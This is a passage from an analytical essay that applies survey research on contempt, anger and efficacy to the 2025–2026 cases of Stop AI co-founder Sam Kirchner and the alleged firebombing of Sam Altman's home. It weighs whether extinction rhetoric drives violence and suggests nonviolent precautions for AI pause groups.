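| British Muslims, violence against civilians | (0.09) | 0.13 | (−0.03) |

Contempt predicted support for violence in all three groups and did not predict peaceful protest in either group where the researchers measured it. The results for anger and belief in success were less consistent. Among British Muslims, anger predicted sympathy for violence against Western soldiers better than contempt did. The researchers suggest that people may see attacks on soldiers as legitimate in a war. Low belief in success was associated with support for violence in only two of the four comparisons. The British survey measured this belief as trust in the government and in the power of voting, whereas the other two measured belief that the group could achieve its aims together.

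The German result for blockades is the most relevant to Stop AI. Students who were willing to block buildings and roads resembled peaceful protesters more than violent ones, in that they were angry but not especially contemptuous. So it would be a mistake to treat everyone who breaks the law at a protest as close to becoming violent.

Hardly any of the German students were willing to use violence. Their average answer was 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the survey mostly compared people who ruled violence out completely with people who almost did. Together, the measured factors explained about 7 per cent of the differences in willingness to use violence, compared with half of those in willingness to protest peacefully. The Indian survey asked whether people understood or supported some groups' reasons for violence "even though I do not condone the violence itself". Agreeing with that statement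 is very different from committing violence.

Each survey also questioned people only once, so the results don't show which came first. Contempt and hopelessness may lead people to support violence, but people who already support it may justify themselves by coming to despise their opponents or deciding that nothing else works.

### What later studies found

A much larger study of climate change supports only part of this account. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* (Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,427 Australians who supported action on climate change, and tried to question them three times over a year. It compared their intentions to take conventional action with their intentions to take radical action, which included breaking the law, using violence and giving money to organisations that sometimes break the law.

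As in the earlier surveys, anger predicted conventional action (0.10) somewhat better than radical action (0.06), though both effects were small. Belief in the group's ability to succeed predicted conventional action (0.17) but was unrelated to radical action (0.01), whereas Tausch and colleagues had found a negative relationship in two comparisons. Hostility to opponents did not predict radical intentions, and people with stronger radical intentions felt slightly warmer towards opponents of climate action (0.12) and had more empathy for them (0.08).

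These last results count against the idea that radicals despise their opponents, but they don't refute it. The researchers measured warmth and empathy rather than contempt, and only 56 of the 1,427 people scored above the middle of the radical scale. Opponents of climate action are also a vague group that includes governments, oil companies and sceptical neighbours, and it is hard to feel contempt for all of them at once. AI activists face a similarly broad problem, but they can name a handful of company heads, so the older surveys may be a better guide to how they feel.

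The best predictor of both conventional action (0.28) and radical action (0.30) was collective victimhood, which here meant believing that supporters of climate action had suffered more than its opponents. A campaign that encourages its members to see themselves as victims might therefore increase support for both marches and sabotage.

Failure can affect members of a movement in opposite ways. In *When social movements fail or succeed*, Carvacho, González and colleagues (2023) gave a made-up report to 368 Chilean students who identified with their country's student movement. The report said either that the movement had succeeded in winning public support and more state spending on education or that it had failed. News of success made students believe more strongly in the group's power. After news of failure, students who had taken part in the movement became more willing to take part again,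 while those who had only sympathised became less willing.

In a second experiment, with 169 people and an invented environmental organisation, failure increased belief in the group's power among people who had previously taken part in non-normative action. Carvacho and colleagues also review earlier studies in which some of those who identified most with a failed group moved towards more radical tactics, while others gave up or tried the same thing again. The committed members who stay in a pause movement after its failures might therefore include the people most open to radical tactics.

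### The two cases

According to Stop AI, in November 2025 Sam Kirchner, one of its two founders, assaulted another member who had refused to give him access to the group's funds, and he made statements renouncing nonviolence. The member feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI kept the money from him, told the police and expelled him. Later on the day of the assault, members met Kirchner, who accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge his actions publicly. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt reproduces the group's statement in her Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

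On the morning of 21 November, members found Kirchner gone and his home unlocked, and they warned the security teams of the main AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that day. Callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go there and murder people. He was also due in court for blocking the company's doors, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest when he didn't appear. No attack followed, and no court has tested the allegations. Goldman's Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

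On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing it and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside. They say he had written about his opposition to AI companies and was carrying a list of their executives. He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty.

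ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at a court hearing on 8 July, Moreno-Gama's lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, so no trial had begun as of July. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a woman who might have been involved, but they had not charged her.

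Moreno-Gama had used the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI told Fortune that he had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Holly Elmore said that PauseAI US organised its volunteers elsewhere, vetted them, and had no reason to think he had much to do with the group.

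Moreno-Gama introduced himself on Stop AI's forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting, several months before the attack. Both organisations forbid even jokes about violence.

Such a rule stops people from using a forum to plan violence or win others over to it, and makes the group's position clear. It can't change the mind of someone who leaves, and moderators then lose track of him. A moderator who gets a question like that could also write to the person privately and, if the answer is worrying, tell someone outside the group. Stop AI told people outside the group about Kirchner, but its members knew him well, and a stranger's single question is much weaker grounds for calling the police.

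### Whether talk of extinction is to blame

Weiss-Blatt, a long-standing critic of both groups, blames their rhetoric. She argues that young and anxious people looking for a purpose can become radical if they keep hearing that extinction is close, even if nobody calls for violence. When people believe everyone is about to die, almost any action to prevent it seems justified. Kirchner said in a 2024 podcast that his criminal record didn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". In December 2024, nearly a year before Kirchner disappeared, Weiss-Blatt publicly asked whether Stop AI was creating the next Unabomber, a reference to the American who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against technology.

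Her warning was prescient, and the reasoning she describes is a real danger. But Kirchner already held these beliefs when he was blocking doors peacefully and accepting arrest, so they can't by themselves explain why he allegedly gave up nonviolence a year later. A great many people have heard that AI may kill everyone, some of them from the heads of AI companies, and hardly any have become violent. In the Australian study, people with stronger radical intentions were slightly less convinced than other supporters that humans cause climate change, the opposite of what one would expect if belief in a catastrophe were the main cause.

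The argument is stronger against some statements than others. A warning that AI may cause extinction describes a danger and leaves open what to do about it. Stop AI went further when it called OpenAI's work the "attempted murder" of everyone on earth. People generally think they may use force against a murderer, so this accusation comes closer than the warning to justifying violence. In a 2024 post quoted by Techdirt, Guido Reichstadter, the group's other founder, wrote that many developers would be shot if people took precautions in proportion to the danger. PauseAI and Stop AI can reasonably defend their warnings about extinction without defending a statement like that.

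Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Fortune that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He distinguished people who want regulation or a pause from people who want to destroy technology by force. He compared today's activists with the Luddites, the nineteenth-century English textile workers who broke machines. In his account, the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly said that nonviolent organising was even more important after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

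This explanation fits the German survey, in which students who doubted their group's power were slightly more willing to use violence. It also complicates Weiss-Blatt's critique, because if activists stopped organising, frightened people would still read about extinction in the news but would have fewer peaceful ways to respond. However, Kirchner had more opportunities for peaceful protest than almost anyone, since he had founded a group that organised it. Those opportunities were not enough in his case, perhaps because he had stopped believing in peaceful protest.

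Personal circumstances may explain much of this. Kirchner had moved from Seattle, spent four months in a homeless shelter and worked as a delivery driver. By November 2025 he was on trial and in a dispute over money with some of the people closest to him. If Moreno-Gama's lawyer is right about the psychosis, it could have affected both what Moreno-Gama believed and what he thought he should do about it. The other explanations may still hold, because a person in crisis may be more easily influenced by what others say about the end of the world.

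### Whether fear, anger or hopelessness fits best

Kirchner's words fit several emotions. He told an interviewer that extinction was "the primary emotional thing driving us", and spoke of preventing the deaths of people he loved, which sounds like fear. He also wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with attempted murder, which sounds like anger. That anger was fairly constructive, because he still wanted a court to act. His alleged renunciation of nonviolence looks more like hopelessness about lawful methods. Moreno-Gama's message that it was time to "actually act" could mean he thought the movement's efforts had been useless, but a volunteer might write the same words to get people to a march.

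Loss of faith in peaceful methods probably fits Kirchner best, because it is the only one of these explanations that concerns what changed. But the evidence is thin. Nobody asked him in November 2025 whether he thought protest could work, and Stop AI was dealing with an emergency when it wrote its account of what he said. Contempt is harder to judge because most of the available quotations come from public campaigning, where people often say harsher things than they feel.

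The surveys may not apply to Moreno-Gama at all. They concern people who act on behalf of a group, and it is unclear whether he saw himself as part of one. Hornsey and colleagues point out that shared identity and norms seem to matter more in violence by groups than in attacks by individuals.

Even with better information, two cases could not show what causes violence. Both men were worried about AI, but they probably would not have joined these forums otherwise. To learn whether that worry made violence more likely, researchers would have to compare worried people with similar people who were not worried, including the great majority who never hurt anyone. This is very hard because violence is so rare. If one worried person in 100,000 became violent, for example, a survey as large as the Australian one would have about a 1.4% chance of including even one such person.

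### What groups can do

Attitude surveys are a weak basis for preventing rare acts of violence, but they give some support to two precautions that groups have other reasons to take.

One option is to offer members a peaceful plan they can believe in. In the Australian study, a stronger belief that their movement could succeed was the only change that came before an increase in people's intentions to take conventional action. The Chilean experiments suggest that news of success strengthens this belief. A pause group could therefore set some goals it can reach within months, such as a legislator's signature or a company's answer to a letter, and tell members honestly when it has reached them. If it exaggerates, members may be more disillusioned later.

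Deadlines need similar care. If a group says extinction is two years away and only a treaty that would take five years can prevent it, it implies to its members that peaceful methods can't work in time. Most AI forecasts are very uncertain, and saying so is more accurate and leaves members a reason to keep lobbying. Governments and companies can also help by responding to lawful protest. Tausch and colleagues argue that ignoring it makes people feel powerless and contemptuous of the political system, and they think this happened after the protests against the Iraq war.

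The other precaution is to blame people for what they do, as PauseAI's rule against attacks on character already requires. The German survey measured contempt with statements such as "I detest people who advocate tuition fees", which are about people rather than anything they did. Reichstadter's claim about OpenAI that "these people want to see you dead" is also an attack on people, and it left nothing to negotiate.

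Nobody has tested whether blaming conduct rather than character produces less contempt, and a member who hears about enough broken promises may come to despise the people who made them. But a group loses little by focusing on conduct even if it doesn't reduce contempt, because accusations about conduct are easier to prove.
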